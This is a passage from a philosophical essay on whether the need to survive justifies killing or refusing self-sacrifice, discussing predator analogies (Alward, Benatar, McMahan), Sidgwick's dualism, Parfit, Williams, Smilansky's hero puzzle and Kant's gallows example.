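The Dutch philosopher Baruch Spinoza came closer to the survival claim in 1670. In chapter 16 of *A Theologico-Political Treatise*, he writes that big fish eat small ones "by sovereign natural right". He reasons that each thing in nature has a right to do whatever it has the power to do, and that each thing tries to preserve itself. This closely resembles Hobbes's right of nature, but Spinoza extends it to fish and refuses to distinguish here between human beings and anything else in nature.

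By this standard you have a right to shoot the stranger if you can. But the gunman also has a right to shoot you both, because natural right forbids only what nobody wants to do or nobody can do. Having such a right therefore means little more than being able to shoot. Spinoza thinks it is much better to follow reason and defend our neighbours' rights as our own than to live this way. He also thinks that wrong is possible only in an organised community, and most people who meet gunmen live in one. He might still let you shoot, because he holds that an agreement binds people only while it is useful to them. But his reason would then depend on his view of agreements, as Hobbes's did, rather than on the comparison with fish.

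### What the lion doesn't understand

Alward (2000), in *The Naïve Argument against Moral Vegetarianism*, defends the view that if it isn't wrong for lions and tigers to eat meat, it isn't wrong for us. People who reject the comparison usually point out that lions don't know right from wrong, or that lions need meat and we don't. Alward argues that both replies fail. His subject is killing animals for food, but much of what he says also applies to killing people.

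Alward answers the first reply with the example of a child, too young to know right from wrong, who is about to cut his sleeping father's throat. Alward says that the killing would be wrong, although nobody should blame the child, and that anyone who can stop the child must do so. Fink (2005), in *The Predation Argument*, reports a similar example from the philosopher Stephen Sapontzis, who imagines a small child tormenting a cat.

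"Wrong" may not be the right word for what the child does, but Alward's main point is sound. A killer's lack of understanding doesn't make the killing harmless or give other people a reason to let it happen. This is a problem for anyone who wants to be in the lion's position. When a lion attacks a person, we don't blame the lion, but we may shoot it. If you really were like a lion when you aimed at the stranger, a passer-by could treat you the same way. Someone too terrified to think at all may briefly be in that position, and then we shouldn't blame her, but we should still take the gun away from her.

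Alward also considers a more sophisticated version of the reply, that acts may be wrong because of the intentions behind them, and lions can't form the relevant intentions. He asks what makes the intention to kill an animal for food wrong when a human being has it. If it is wrong because the result is bad, the result is just as bad when a lion causes it, and we should prevent it. Another possible answer is that the killer would have to accept that others may treat him the same way, which no rational being could do. Alward objects that this answer doesn't protect pigs and cows, because they aren't rational beings and so aren't relevantly similar to the killer.

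That may be a problem for vegetarians, but not in the threat case, where the stranger is as rational as you are and could just as easily have been the one told to shoot.

### What the lion needs

The other reply is that a lion has to eat meat or die. Alward compares the lion to an innocent person with a gun to her head, who will die unless she kills someone else. One innocent person dies either way, so he treats the two outcomes as morally equivalent and concludes that a lion facing a single choice between killing and starving would do no wrong. Someone who believes in a strict duty not to kill would reject this reasoning if killer and victim were both human. But a lion has to keep killing for as long as it lives. If the woman had to kill four people to save herself, the result would be worse than her own death. Alward argues that, likewise, if killing animals for food is wrong, a lion's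 long life is worse than its early death by starvation.

Predators kill in large numbers. Michigan Tech's *Isle Royale Wolf Population Nears Historic High as Moose Numbers Plummet* (2026) reports about 37 wolves and 524 moose on an island in Lake Superior where researchers have counted both species for 68 years. Wolves killed about 24 per cent of the moose over the past year, which is at least 125 moose, or more than three for each wolf. At that rate, a wolf that hunts for six years would kill about twenty moose.

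Alward concludes that lions' need for meat doesn't make them relevantly different from us. If it is wrong for us to kill animals for food, it is wrong for lions too, or at least something we should prevent. Pet owners who can't find another food for their carnivores would then have to put them down. Alward ends by jokingly telling vegetarians to kill their kitties, because he thinks the absurdity of this advice counts against vegetarianism.

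His point about numbers is a stronger objection to the survival claim. If the lion is innocent because it needs to kill, then need can justify any number of killings, and a man who could stay alive only by killing a new person every month would be allowed to do so for the rest of his life. Hardly anyone believes that. If the lion is instead innocent because it doesn't understand what it is doing, then the second premise is false, because a person who must kill to live has the same need but understands what he is doing.

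Predators' innocence seems to depend on their lack of understanding. A well-fed cat that kills a bird doesn't need the food, yet few people think the cat has done wrong. Alward might disagree, since he says that one might think a sea lion does something wrong when it kills penguins for sport. The penguins do suffer a harm that it would be better to prevent. But that is equally true when the sea lion is hungry, so the harm doesn't show that hunger makes predators innocent.

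### Benatar's answers

Benatar (2001), in *Why the Naïve Argument against Moral Vegetarianism Really is Naïve*, argues that Alward has refuted only the crudest form of moral vegetarianism, on which it is always wrong to eat an animal that someone has killed for food. Many vegetarians hold only that this is wrong unless there are "very weighty reasons" for it. Because survival is such a reason and enjoying the taste is not, they can say that Inuit cut off by snow and ice may kill animals for food, while people with a supermarket nearby may not.

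Benatar points out that almost everybody thinks about killing *people* in the same way, so this isn't an exception invented to save vegetarianism. They believe killing people is wrong without a very weighty reason, and only absolutists think no reason could be enough. The rest disagree about which reasons qualify. Some accept only self-defence against a deliberate attacker, while others would allow people hiding from murderers to kill a baby whose crying will give them away. People also disagree about executing murderers and about killing someone who is dying in agony.

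Benatar then rejects the comparison between the lion and the woman with a gun to her head. Her victims are people, who have morally important characteristics that a zebra probably lacks, such as self-awareness. Someone can therefore consistently think that survival justifies killing many zebras but not many people. Benatar thinks the Inuit hunter is a better comparison for the lion, since he too must keep killing animals to live. One might object that the hunter is human and the lion isn't, but Benatar replies that the victim's characteristics may be what matters, whoever the killer is.

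Alward himself had made a similar point. When a critic objected that some animals eat their own young and that we may not copy them, he answered that whether an act is permissible may depend on what the victim is like. That seems right, but it means that a lion eating a zebra can't show that you may kill a person. The relevant comparison is a lion eating a person, and nobody thinks we should let that happen.

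Benatar also denies that lions do wrong. A volcanic eruption that kills people is bad but not wrong. Lions and babies are no more responsible for what they do than volcanoes are, he says, so we should describe the deaths they cause in the same way. Alward had called the choice of words a "purely verbal issue", because we should prevent the killing whatever we call it. Benatar replies that we needn't always prevent it. You can stop a child from killing by taking away his knife, but the most humane way to stop a lion is to kill it. A deontological duty not to kill already rules out some ways of saving people, and Benatar argues that anyone who accepts this can also think we must leave the lion alone.

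### A lion that could weigh reasons

Benatar's Inuit hunter is the best support the comparison offers for the survival claim. If he may kill a seal to stay alive and you may not kill one for fun, need matters morally, but as a reason he can weigh against the harm to the seal. Benatar adds that if the Inuit could change their circumstances so that they no longer depended on meat, they would have a duty to do so. That duty would make no sense if need exempted them from morality. So the hunter has a limited permission to kill seals, and extending it to killing people would take a further argument.

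Fink imagines carnivorous aliens who can live only on human flesh and are far more intelligent than we are. He uses them to question the idea that we should protect humans but not sheep from wolves because human lives are worth more than wolves' lives. The aliens are also a good test of the second premise, because they need to kill, as lions do, and can weigh reasons, as we can. If needing to kill were enough to justify it, an alien that ate one person a month for centuries would never do anything wrong. Benatar can avoid this conclusion because he thinks the victim's characteristics may matter, and ours don't depend on how intelligent the predator is.

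Suppose that a lion became able to reason as well as we can but still needed meat. Act consequentialism would require it to starve if hunting would harm its prey more than it would benefit the lion. Benatar's more moderate vegetarian would let it keep hunting zebras, but would presumably expect it to kill them quickly and to accept another food if somebody found one. The predator argument implies that the lion's new ability would make no difference, and that it could still eat a child whenever it was hungry enough. Most people will think that the lion now owes the child something, even though the only change is that it can reason and so understand why it has that obligation.

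The ability to weigh reasons doesn't prove that any particular duty exists. A follower of Hobbes could say that the lion now understands that nothing obliges it to starve. But he would have to defend that claim with an argument about obligation, such as the one from mutual benefit. He couldn't defend it by citing ordinary lions, because they have no obligations at all, not even the ones he thinks humans have when they are safe.

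Saying that killing to live is natural does not justify it either. Fink points out that it is natural for strong animals to dominate weak ones and to fight over mates, and perhaps natural for human beings to make war. Evolution favours whatever behaviour passes on an animal's genes, which has no obvious connection with what is right.

### Should we stop predators?

An act consequentialist sees predation as a very large number of bad outcomes. McMahan argues in *The Moral Problem of Predation* that suffering is bad for whoever experiences it, and that it is as bad for a gazelle when a tiger causes it as when a person does. He cites Arthur Schopenhauer, who told anyone who thought the world held more pleasure than pain to compare the feelings of an animal eating another with those of the animal being eaten. McMahan adds that each meal deprives the prey of all the meals it would otherwise have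 had. Yet he calls lions "neither immoral nor cruel". Sittler's *How should vegetarians actually live?*, an Oxford student's prize essay, also separates the guilt of an agent from the wrongness of what happens.

So a consequentialist can accept that lions are innocent without accepting that killing to live is fine. But if predation is bad, it seems that we should stop it. Michael Raynor, a reader of The New York Review of Books, put this objection to Peter Singer in 1992. He argued that if the suffering of animals makes it wrong to eat them, we should also stop wolves from eating moose, which he thought ridiculous. Singer replied that such consequences are "not absurd, just largely unachievable". In *Food for Thought* (1973), an earlier exchange with the reader David Rosinger, Singer had said that interfering would be right if we could be reasonably certain that it would greatly reduce killing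 and suffering in the long run. In practice he would leave wild animals alone, because people who try to improve nature usually make things worse.

Some philosophers try to avoid even this hypothetical duty. Tom Regan, whom Fink quotes, argued that wolves aren't moral agents and can't violate a sheep's rights, so we have no duty to defend those rights against them. Fink objects that a wolf can't violate a person's rights either, but we must still help a person whom a wolf attacks. *Innocent Threats and the Moral Problem of Carnivorous Animals* (Ebert and Machan, 2012) makes the related objection that Regan's theory sometimes implies a duty *not* to help someone in danger, which Regan would not have wanted. Benatar's answer is safer, because he grants that predation is bad and denies only that we must prevent every bad thing. An act consequentialist can't give that answer and has to rely on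 the likely results.

McMahan argues only that we have a moral reason to reduce predation, and that other considerations may outweigh this reason. He thinks the risk of making things worse usually outweighs it for now, because without predators herbivores may multiply until they starve. But he expects ecologists to get better at predicting such effects, and suggests that we might one day sterilise predators or alter their genes so that their descendants eat plants. *Nature without Suffering* (2024) defends turning carnivores into herbivores, and cites an estimate that predation causes 55 per cent of deaths among land vertebrates.

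One of McMahan's examples was Isle Royale, where inbreeding had nearly wiped out the wolves and moose were multiplying. Three ecologists wanted to bring in more wolves. McMahan conceded that this might be better than leaving the moose to starve, but he would have preferred to limit their numbers by sterilising them, once that became possible. In 2018 and 2019 the National Park Service brought in 19 wolves, partly because moose were damaging the forest. Michigan Tech reports that there were 2,000 moose in 2019, and the population has since fallen by about three quarters. This year, for the first time since the project began, the researchers saw no calves during their winter count. Young balsam firs, which moose eat, still grew only 2.7 centimetres over the year, compared with about 20 when few moose are feeding on them.

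A consequentialist can't tell from these figures whether the wolves made things better. She would also need to know how many moose would otherwise have starved, and how slowly. If that is hard to work out for one closely studied island, she has a good reason not to interfere with lions in Africa for now.

Others think we should leave predators alone even if we could predict the results. In *Preserving predation*, Hampton, Newsome and colleagues (2025) observe that wildlife managers give veterinary treatment to some animals injured by predators. They think such treatment can conflict with protecting wildness and biodiversity, and they find no strong ethical justification for interfering with predation. Even if they are right, they would leave a wounded buffalo to die because predation is an essential ecological process, and that is no reason to let anyone kill the stranger in the threat case.

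After McMahan wrote about predation in a newspaper, the ecologist Paul Falkowski told him that food webs have no moral values and that McMahan's values were not "the values of nature". McMahan replied that we can't learn from biology whether suffering is bad. Falkowski's comment is at least as much a problem for people who cite lions in defence of killing to survive as it is for McMahan. If food webs have no moral values, the behaviour of lions can't show that killing is permissible.

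## Whether it is rational to give up your life for others

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) remarks in *Reasons and Persons* that, like his cat, he often simply does what he wants to do, but unlike the cat, he can ask whether he has good reason to do it. Someone who badly wants to live can ask this about staying alive, and the answer may differ from the moral one. In the rescue case, you might be sure that you are morally permitted to let the two strangers die but still wonder whether you would be making a mistake. Or you might be sure that you morally ought to save them but wonder why you should if it means dying.

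Here, an act is rational if you would have enough reason to do it once you knew the relevant facts. Parfit (2002), in *What We Could Rationally Will*, gives the example of a man who would die if he ate walnuts. He has a reason to avoid them even before his doctor tells him this. Philosophers disagree about whether you also have a reason to prevent two strangers' deaths if you don't care about them.

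### Sidgwick's two principles

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that reason couldn't settle this question. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he examined two principles that each seemed to him evident on reflection. One is that you should promote everybody's good, because your own is no more important than anyone else's "from the point of view of the universe". The other is that you should promote your own good. You are a separate person with a single life, and it seems rational to care about how that life goes in a way that you don't care about other people's.

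In the rescue case, where you have 40 years left and the strangers have 30 each, you should die according to the first principle but live according to the second. Sidgwick found no further principle to rank them. He thought there was no rational way to compare the two reasons at all. This differs from the reasons being equally strong, in which case adding a third stranger would make the first one stronger. On his view, even if a million people were about to drown, it would be rational either to let them drown or to die for them.

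According to *The Dualism of the Practical Reason* (2008), Sidgwick thought only a just God could remove the conflict. If God compensated you after death, saving the strangers would be best for you as well as for them. Sidgwick didn't think he could prove there was such a God. The paper also points out a problem in the theory itself, since two principles that contradict each other can't both be self-evident. In *Sidgwick and the dualism of practical reason*, Frankena (1974) says this problem arises because Sidgwick treats both principles as absolute. If each principle gives you only a reason that other reasons may outweigh, they no longer contradict each other. But we then have to say which is stronger when your life is at stake.

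### Other people's lives as reasons

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that other people's interests give you reasons regardless of what you want. He began with reasons about your own future. If you will be in Italy next year and will need to speak Italian, you have a reason to start learning it now, even if you have no desire to. Seeing that you have this reason may make you want to learn, so the desire needn't come first.

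Nagel then asked what you think when somebody hurts you. Besides disliking it, you think he has a reason to stop, which is that a person is in pain, not that the person is you. But then you have the same reason to stop when you are hurting someone else. Nagel thought that if you deny this, you fail to see yourself as one person among others who are just as real. In the rescue case, if you were in the water, you would think that whoever was in the boat had a reason to save you. So you have such a reason when you are in the boat. This is a good argument that the reason exists, but it doesn't show that the reason is strong enough to die for.

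To compare the strength of self-interested and impartial reasons, Parfit imagines that you and a stranger named Black are trapped in collapsing wreckage after an earthquake, and that rescuers can save either her life or your leg. He thinks you could rationally choose to keep your leg, because that would be much better for you, or to save Black, because you could rationally regard her well-being as mattering as much as yours and dying is much worse than losing a leg. But he thinks that if Black is young and can expect a good life, she could not rationally choose to die so that you could keep your leg.

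Parfit (2016) applies this approach to Sidgwick's problem in *Conflicting Reasons*. He holds that there are only imprecise truths about how strongly self-interest weighs against the general good. Suppose, using invented numbers, that your own years count for at least as much as other people's and at most ten times as much, with no exact truth in between. Your 40 years are then equivalent to anything from 40 to 400. The strangers' 60 years lie within that range, so it would be rational to die for them and also rational to refuse. If 14 strangers with 30 years each were drowning, their 420 years would exceed that range, and refusing would be irrational. Dying for one stranger with 30 years would be irrational, because 30 is below the range.

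This result requires the imprecision. If your years counted for exactly ten times as much, both choices would be rational only when the strangers stood to lose exactly 400 years. Thomas Hurka, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts that your freedom to choose can depend on a claim as abstract as that reasons have no exact strength. Michael Smith, in *Desires, values, reasons, and the dualism of practical reason*, suspects that Parfit's account of reasons leads back to Sidgwick's conflict anyway.

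Parfit seems right to disagree with Sidgwick about extreme cases. Someone who let a city drown to avoid a headache would be acting against reason, which is hard to explain if self-interested reasons can't be compared with impartial ones. If they can be compared when you would only get a headache, it would be strange if they couldn't be compared when you would die.

### What evolution might explain away

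Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek go further than Parfit. They believe that all reasons for action are impartial, so you have no more reason to save your own life than to save a similar life of someone else. On their view it would be irrational to let the two strangers die. They first published their main argument in 2012, and Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, defend it against critics. In outline, it runs as follows:

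1. Evolution would have made us believe that our own survival is especially important whether or not this is true, because creatures who cared about surviving left more descendants.
2. So the fact that this belief seems obvious is poor evidence for it.
3. Evolution would not have made us believe that a stranger's good matters as much as our own, because helping strangers who will never repay us seldom helps us to leave descendants.
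4. The best explanation of why thoughtful people believe this is that they worked it out by reasoning.
5. So when the two beliefs conflict, we should trust the impartial one.

The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp objected that evolution doesn't favour pure self-interest either. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, asked whether he would lay down his life for his brother, said no, but he would for two brothers or eight cousins. Full brothers share half their genes on average, and first cousins an eighth, so on average either sacrifice would save as many of Haldane's genes as it lost. Dying for ten brothers would save more, but a purely selfish man who didn't care about his brothers wouldn't do it. Singer and de Lazari-Radek accept this, but reply that staying alive nearly always improves your chances of having and raising children, while dying for strangers almost never does. This reply is enough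 for the rescue case, because nobody in the water is a relative.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek use the argument against another of Parfit's examples. After a shipwreck, you can save either yourself or a stranger who has somewhat longer to live. Parfit says that even if saving yourself is wrong, it makes things only slightly worse, so a weak moral reason opposes a strong selfish one and you have sufficient reason to save yourself. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that the moral reason looks weak only from your own point of view. Viewed impartially, you and the stranger each have a strong reason to want to live, and hers is stronger. They also suspect that people agree with Parfit because they are thinking about what would motivate them rather than what would justify their choice. They report Parfit's reply that your own point of view is the one you actually have, and that it is harder to believe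 you should ignore this.

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, argues that the evolutionary argument would also discredit its proponents' own position. The impartial principle requires you to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. To conclude that you should die to save strangers, you also have to believe that suffering and death are bad for people. Evolution explains that belief at least as easily as it explains selfishness, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary origin discredits your belief that your own survival is especially important, it also discredits your belief that drowning would be bad for the strangers. If you may keep the second belief because it still seems true after careful thought, a selfish person may keep the first for the same reason.

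One might answer that we know pain is bad because we feel it. Kahane replies that feeling what pain is like may not be the same as perceiving that it is bad. The answer also helps less with death, which nobody has felt. Hedonists such as Singer and de Lazari-Radek, who think that only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, could say that drowning is bad because of the pleasure it prevents. But most people who would risk their lives to save a stranger think the stranger would lose more than pleasure by dying.

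Crisp once defended something like Sidgwick's conflict, and still thinks that self-interest survives the evolutionary argument as well as benevolence does. But in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Crisp (2025) doubts the authority of self-interest for a different reason. He imagines visiting two planets. On one, rational beings throw away happiness for no reason. On the other, they care about happiness but give no weight to whose it is. Crisp finds it easier to doubt the rationality of the first group.

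Most people will probably agree with him. If so, it can be rational to die for strangers, since the inhabitants of the second planet would do it without making any mistake. But the example doesn't show that people who favour themselves are making a mistake. To show that, Singer and de Lazari-Radek need an argument that discredits self-interest and nothing else, and Kahane gives good reasons to think that evolution doesn't provide one.

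### What people live for

Bernard Williams thought that arguments like these start in the wrong place. Some of your desires depend on your being alive. You want to eat next week if you are still here, but that desire doesn't give you a reason to stay alive. Other desires do, such as wanting to bring up your daughter or finish a symphony. Williams called these categorical desires because they don't depend on your being alive.

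In a 1976 essay, Williams used this idea against impartial morality. Nobody can care what morality requires unless he has some interest in continuing to live, and that interest comes from commitments like these. Yet impartial morality requires him to give them up whenever other people would gain more. Williams thought this can become quite unreasonable, because it requires a man to sacrifice what gives him "any interest in being around in that world at all". His objection goes beyond the size of the loss. To an impartial observer, a composer's symphony is one unfinished work among thousands. The composer can't see it like that, because she decides what else is worth doing partly by what the symphony means to her. If she stops caring about it, she may stop caring about anything, rather than become a neutral judge of everybody's projects.

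Williams also denied that strangers' lives give you reasons regardless of what you want. He argued in 1979 that you have a reason to do something only if you could come to see this by reasoning soundly from what you already care about. On his view, a false belief doesn't give you a reason, so a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink petrol that he believes is gin. Williams took another example from a Henry James story, in which Owen Wingrave's family insist that he must become a soldier because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and Williams thought that his family's insistence gives him no reason to enlist. In the same way, if no amount of clear thinking would bring you to care about the two strangers, Williams's view implies that people may call you selfish or brutal but can't truthfully call you irrational.

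In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit answers Williams with the example of a man who knows that he will be in agony tomorrow unless he takes a pill today. The man has thought about this carefully and doesn't care. On Williams's view he has no reason to take the pill, which is very hard to believe. Williams could reply that there are no such people, and that we call the man irrational only because we can't help supposing that he will care tomorrow. But Nagel's point about Italian applies here. If the man's future pain gives him a reason now, even though he is indifferent to it, reasons don't always depend on present motives. It is then possible that a stranger's death gives you a reason even if you are indifferent to it.

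### Losing yourself

*Sacrifices of Self* (Carbonell 2014) supports Williams's other argument, which doesn't depend on his theory of reasons. Carbonell describes William Queen, an American federal agent who infiltrated a criminal motorcycle club in the late 1990s. Queen had prepared for violence, but not for losing track of who he was. Because he had long hair and a beard, and gang members might recognise him anywhere, he could no longer take his children to a restaurant or feel like the conscientious father he thought he was. Carbonell also cites an experiment in which 48 police officers practised a false identity for three weeks. Ten said the identity had come back when they hadn't called on it, and observers saw about two thirds of the officers acting in character outside the course.

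Carbonell argues that damage of this kind is more than a loss of well-being. To say that somebody's life has gone better or worse, we have to assume that a fairly stable person is living it, and what is good for Queen differs from what is good for the gang member he was turning into. She compares becoming a different person to dying, because in both cases the person who was living the life is lost. So if we counted the loss of Queen's identity as 10 units of well-being and the crimes he prevented as 15, the comparison would leave something out even if the numbers were right. The same may be true of weighing your 40 years against the strangers' 60.

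This makes your death harder to weigh, but we can still weigh it against other losses. Carbonell considers a rule that morality can never require people to give up their identity or their ability to act as moral agents, but doubts that it would work, because others may stand to lose the same things. A soldier may risk her own autonomy to protect other people's, and a rule that protected only hers would favour her over them. In the rescue case, each of the two strangers in the water will lose everything you would lose, including whatever they live for. Perhaps we can't measure a self in the same units as money or comfort, but we can compare one self with two others.

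### Dying for what you live for

People can have reason to die for the same commitments that give them reason to live. A father who lives for his daughter may drown to save her, and it would be odd to say that he threw away his reason for living. Williams saw no contradiction in dying for such a commitment, because if only your death will secure it, staying alive would mean living without the thing you were living for. His argument makes the rationality of self-sacrifice depend on what each person cares about most, so it can't show that self-sacrifice is irrational in general.

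That is plausible for people who die for their children or their country, or for their pupils, as Liviu Librescu did. It is less satisfying when the people in danger are strangers. Suppose that the composer and a lifeboat volunteer of thirty years could each save the same two swimmers by dying. On Williams's view, the volunteer may have a compelling reason to go in and the composer none, although the same lives are at stake. Someone convinced by Nagel will say that both have a reason to go in, and that the composer also has an unusually strong reason to stay out. This seems a better description, because it explains why the composer might feel torn. Williams's argument also doesn't justify refusal by a man with no great projects who enjoys television and his dog, though most people who would let the composer refuse would let him refuse too.

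In the threat case, the appeal to commitments can instead support giving up your life. For some people, not being a murderer is among the things they live for. Socrates seems to have been one of them, since he refused to arrest Leon. If such a person shoots the stranger, she stays alive but may lose what Carbonell thinks Queen was losing. Carbonell reports that soldiers sometimes come home feeling tainted by things they didn't do, so a person who has killed somebody innocent to save herself might well feel that she hadn't survived intact. If what matters is staying yourself, it can be more rational to let the gunman kill you.

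### Noble but irrational

The American philosopher Douglas Portmore's theory implies that dying for the two strangers is morally permitted but irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory starts from ordinary generosity. Suppose you can give ten units of good to someone else or keep nine for yourself. Most people think either choice is reasonable. But if your reason to keep the nine is stronger, giving away the ten is irrational because it goes against the balance of your reasons.

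Portmore avoids this by judging whole plans before single acts. A rational plan strikes a reasonable balance between your good and other people's, and an act is rational if it belongs to some rational plan. You could help at the food bank today and relax tomorrow, or relax today and help tomorrow. Both plans are balanced, so helping and relaxing are both rational today.

A rescuer who dies cannot restore the balance later, and she loses so much that her reasons, taken together, favour a plan in which she lives. Portmore accepts that her sacrifice is therefore irrational, and thinks it is enough if most generous acts are not. Carneades similarly called a man just but foolish if he would rather drown than push someone off a plank.

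A friend who believed this and knew all the facts would have to tell the rescuer that she was making a mistake, not merely that she was free to stay in the boat. That is hard to accept, and the idea of balance doesn't support it very well. Balance is a sensible rule for spending weekends, because there will be other chances to help, but two people who are drowning can't be saved later. The idea has strange results even for ordinary giving. Hurka points out that on Portmore's theory a life of constant giving is irrational as a whole, yet until near its end each gift is rational, because the giver could still make up for it later.

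Other philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman, take the opposite view. They hold that the rescuer does what she has most reason to do, and that someone who stays in the boat makes a mistake, but one that morality permits because the right choice would have required such a sacrifice.

Both theories assume that a reason to do something always counts towards requiring it. Some philosophers think that a reason can justify an act without counting towards requiring it. If your reason to stay alive is like this, it can make it reasonable to refuse to save the strangers without making it unreasonable to save them. But then Igor, the old man who stayed in his burning flat for nobody's benefit, would have had no selfish reason that required him to leave. Perhaps your reason to live does require you to leave a burning flat when you have no reason to stay, but you may set it aside for somebody else's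 sake. That would fit most people's judgments about both Igor and the rescuer, though it needs an explanation of why other people's needs allow you to set that reason aside.

The dispute also bears on what morality can demand. Portmore argues in *Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism* that if we sometimes have decisive reason to act wrongly, we might as well ignore morality and ask only what our reasons support. So anyone who says that you must die for the strangers, and wants you to take this seriously, must show that dying would at least be rational. The same goes for the duty to die rather than shoot an innocent person. If it is rational to refuse the gunman, then a moral reason can outweigh the rest of your life, even though you won't live to be compensated for the loss. It is then unclear why the lives of two strangers, or of two hundred, could never outweigh it.

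### The hero who is worth too much

Saul Smilansky (2021), in *A Puzzle about Self-Sacrificing Altruism*, argues that heroes who die to save one ordinary person usually make a mistake. Suppose a woman swims out to save a stranger and drowns. Before she went in, they were of equal worth. By going in, she became a hero, a rare kind of person whose existence makes the world better. The world has therefore lost a hero in exchange for an ordinary man, and the exchange looks worse the more we admire what she did.

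He supports this with cases in which most people agree that a sacrifice would be a mistake, such as running into a burning house to save a hamster, or three decent young people dying to save a hateful bully. Smilansky thinks it would be a mistake for even one of them to die for the bully. He also proposes the Test of Hope, in which you learn that either a rescuer or the man she tried to save has drowned, but not which. He expects you to hope that the rescuer survived, even if the man was a perfectly decent person.

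The calculation is flawed because it counts the loss of a hero's extra worth, which the woman couldn't have kept by staying on the beach. Smilansky assumes that all or most of that extra worth comes from doing the heroic act, so if the woman stays, she is an ordinary person. The table again uses invented numbers, giving an ordinary person a worth of 1 and a hero a worth of 3.

| What she does | Who is alive afterwards | Total worth |
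|---|---|---|
| Stays on the beach | An ordinary woman | 1 |
| Saves him and drowns | An ordinary man | 1 |
| Saves him and survives | A hero and an ordinary man | 4 |

Saving a drowning man and dying in the process is no worse than staying out of the water, and any chance of surviving makes the attempt better. If two men are drowning, dying to save them leaves two people alive instead of one. Smilansky's supporting cases don't depend on the hero's extra worth either. A hamster's life matters less than an ordinary person's, and perhaps a bully's does too, so dying to save either would be a mistake even if the sacrifice made nobody more valuable.

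Smilansky mentions the possibility that the woman already had the extra worth in her character before she went in, but he thinks that someone who considers such a sacrifice and stops short is worth much less than someone who makes it. If that is right, she can't keep most of the value by staying out of the water.

The argument works better for someone who is already a hero. Suppose the woman risked her life to save a child years ago and survived. If she now drowns saving an ordinary man, the world loses 3 and keeps 1. Smilansky recognizes that heroes would then have to stop being heroes, and admits that this at first seems absurd. One could reply that everybody above some level of basic decency is equally worth saving, which would still explain the cases of the hamster and the bully. He answers that this ignores how exceptional heroes are, and that we would still hope for the hero to survive.

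We might hope so, but the hope may only reflect a feeling that good people deserve good luck. Smilansky himself says we may hope a poor person wins the lottery without being entitled to rig it. The argument may also fail if the woman uses it herself, because he thinks her standing as a hero may last only if she doesn't later show serious cowardice or egotism. If she lets a man drown because she considers herself too valuable to lose, she may no longer have the worth that was her reason for staying on the beach.

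## Whether people can overcome the desire to live

A rescuer can be making a mistake, and a man who stays on the beach can be failing in a duty, only if each of them could have chosen differently. Many people who say that morality stops at survival doubt this. They think that nobody can really choose death over life, so it is pointless to argue about whether anyone should. In full, their argument is:

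1. People can be required to do only what they can do.
2. Nobody can choose to die when they could stay alive instead.
3. So nobody can be required to choose to die.

Philosophers call the first premise "ought implies can", and most accept some version of it. If you can't swim, you have no duty to swim out to two drowning strangers, though you may still have a duty to throw them a rope.

The second premise is false as it stands. In the summer of 1941, SS officers at Auschwitz picked ten prisoners to starve to death because another prisoner had disappeared. One of the ten, Franciszek Gajowniczek, cried out for his wife and children. Maximilian Kolbe, a Polish priest, offered to take his place, and the guards killed him about two weeks later. Gajowniczek lived until 1995.

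A defender might make the weaker claim that *most* people can't do what Kolbe did. But then the argument exempts only those people. Any duty to die for others would still bind those brave enough to fulfill it, and it is odd that being brave should give someone a heavier duty. People would also struggle to know in advance whether they were exempt, because few have ever been in a position to find out.

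### When "I can't" is true

Someone who stays in the boat and says "I can't" may mean that her foot is trapped, or that she is so frightened that her legs won't move. She may mean that she could jump but would find it terribly hard, or she may just not want to.

If she is physically unable to jump, she has no duty to. If she finds it very hard, we may blame her less for staying, but difficulty doesn't usually cancel a duty. You may have to testify against your own brother, for example, even though it is very hard. Not wanting to jump makes no difference, since we need duties mainly for things that people may not want to do.

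Suppose a man says that he can't go into the surf to save two people he thinks are strangers, then learns that one of them is his daughter and dives in. The waves and his muscles are the same as before, so neither was stopping him. If his foot had been trapped, learning who was in the water wouldn't have freed him. His dive proves that his fear of death could be overcome, but not quite that he could have gone in for strangers, because perhaps only love for his daughter could overcome it.

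Real panic is more like the trapped foot. But while a person who freezes in the rescue case lets the strangers drown, a person who freezes in the threat case doesn't shoot, and so does what the duty not to kill requires. To plead inability in the threat case, someone who shoots would have to say that she couldn't stop herself from aiming and pulling the trigger. This may be true of someone who fires in a moment of blind terror, but it is much harder to believe of a soldier in a firing squad who reloads and takes aim for hours.

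### Kant's gallows

Kant gives an example that bears directly on the second premise in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). He imagines a man who says that he can't resist his lust, and argues that the man would find he could resist it if he knew that he would be hanged immediately after satisfying it. Kant then supposes that the man's ruler orders him to give false evidence against an honourable person whom the ruler wants to destroy, and will hang him at once if he refuses. Kant thinks the man may not dare to say that he *would* overcome his love of life, however great it is, and refuse, but must admit without hesitation that he *could*.

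The man threatened with the gallows is in nearly the same position as the person in the threat case, since his lie would destroy an innocent person. The lust example shows that people call a desire irresistible when they have never had a strong enough reason to resist it. But in that example the man resists lust because he fears death, and Kant can't threaten him with anything worse than death to test whether he can resist that fear too.

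According to Kant, the man judges that he can refuse because he is aware that he ought to. This uses "ought implies can" in the opposite direction from the argument about inability. That argument starts from the claim that people can't choose death and concludes that they have no duty to, while Kant starts from the man's duty to refuse and concludes that he can. Both inferences are valid if the principle is true, so we can't use the principle to decide which to accept.

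The example therefore assumes what it needs to prove when it is used as a reply to someone who denies the duty. Kant more or less says so when he calls our awareness of the moral law a "fact of reason", meaning that we can't derive it from anything more basic, including any prior knowledge that we are free. Hobbes thought that terror of immediate death removes the obligation, and a follower of his will reply that he is not aware of any such fact.

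Even apart from the duty, the man has ordinary reasons to think that he could refuse, since staying silent takes no strength or skill and he knows that others have refused. Kant claims that everyone can always obey morality, because that depends only on the principle we act on, while hardly anyone can make himself happy, because that depends on our power to get what we want. His claim about morality is easier to believe about refusing to lie than about swimming to rescue someone, though even a weak swimmer can try.

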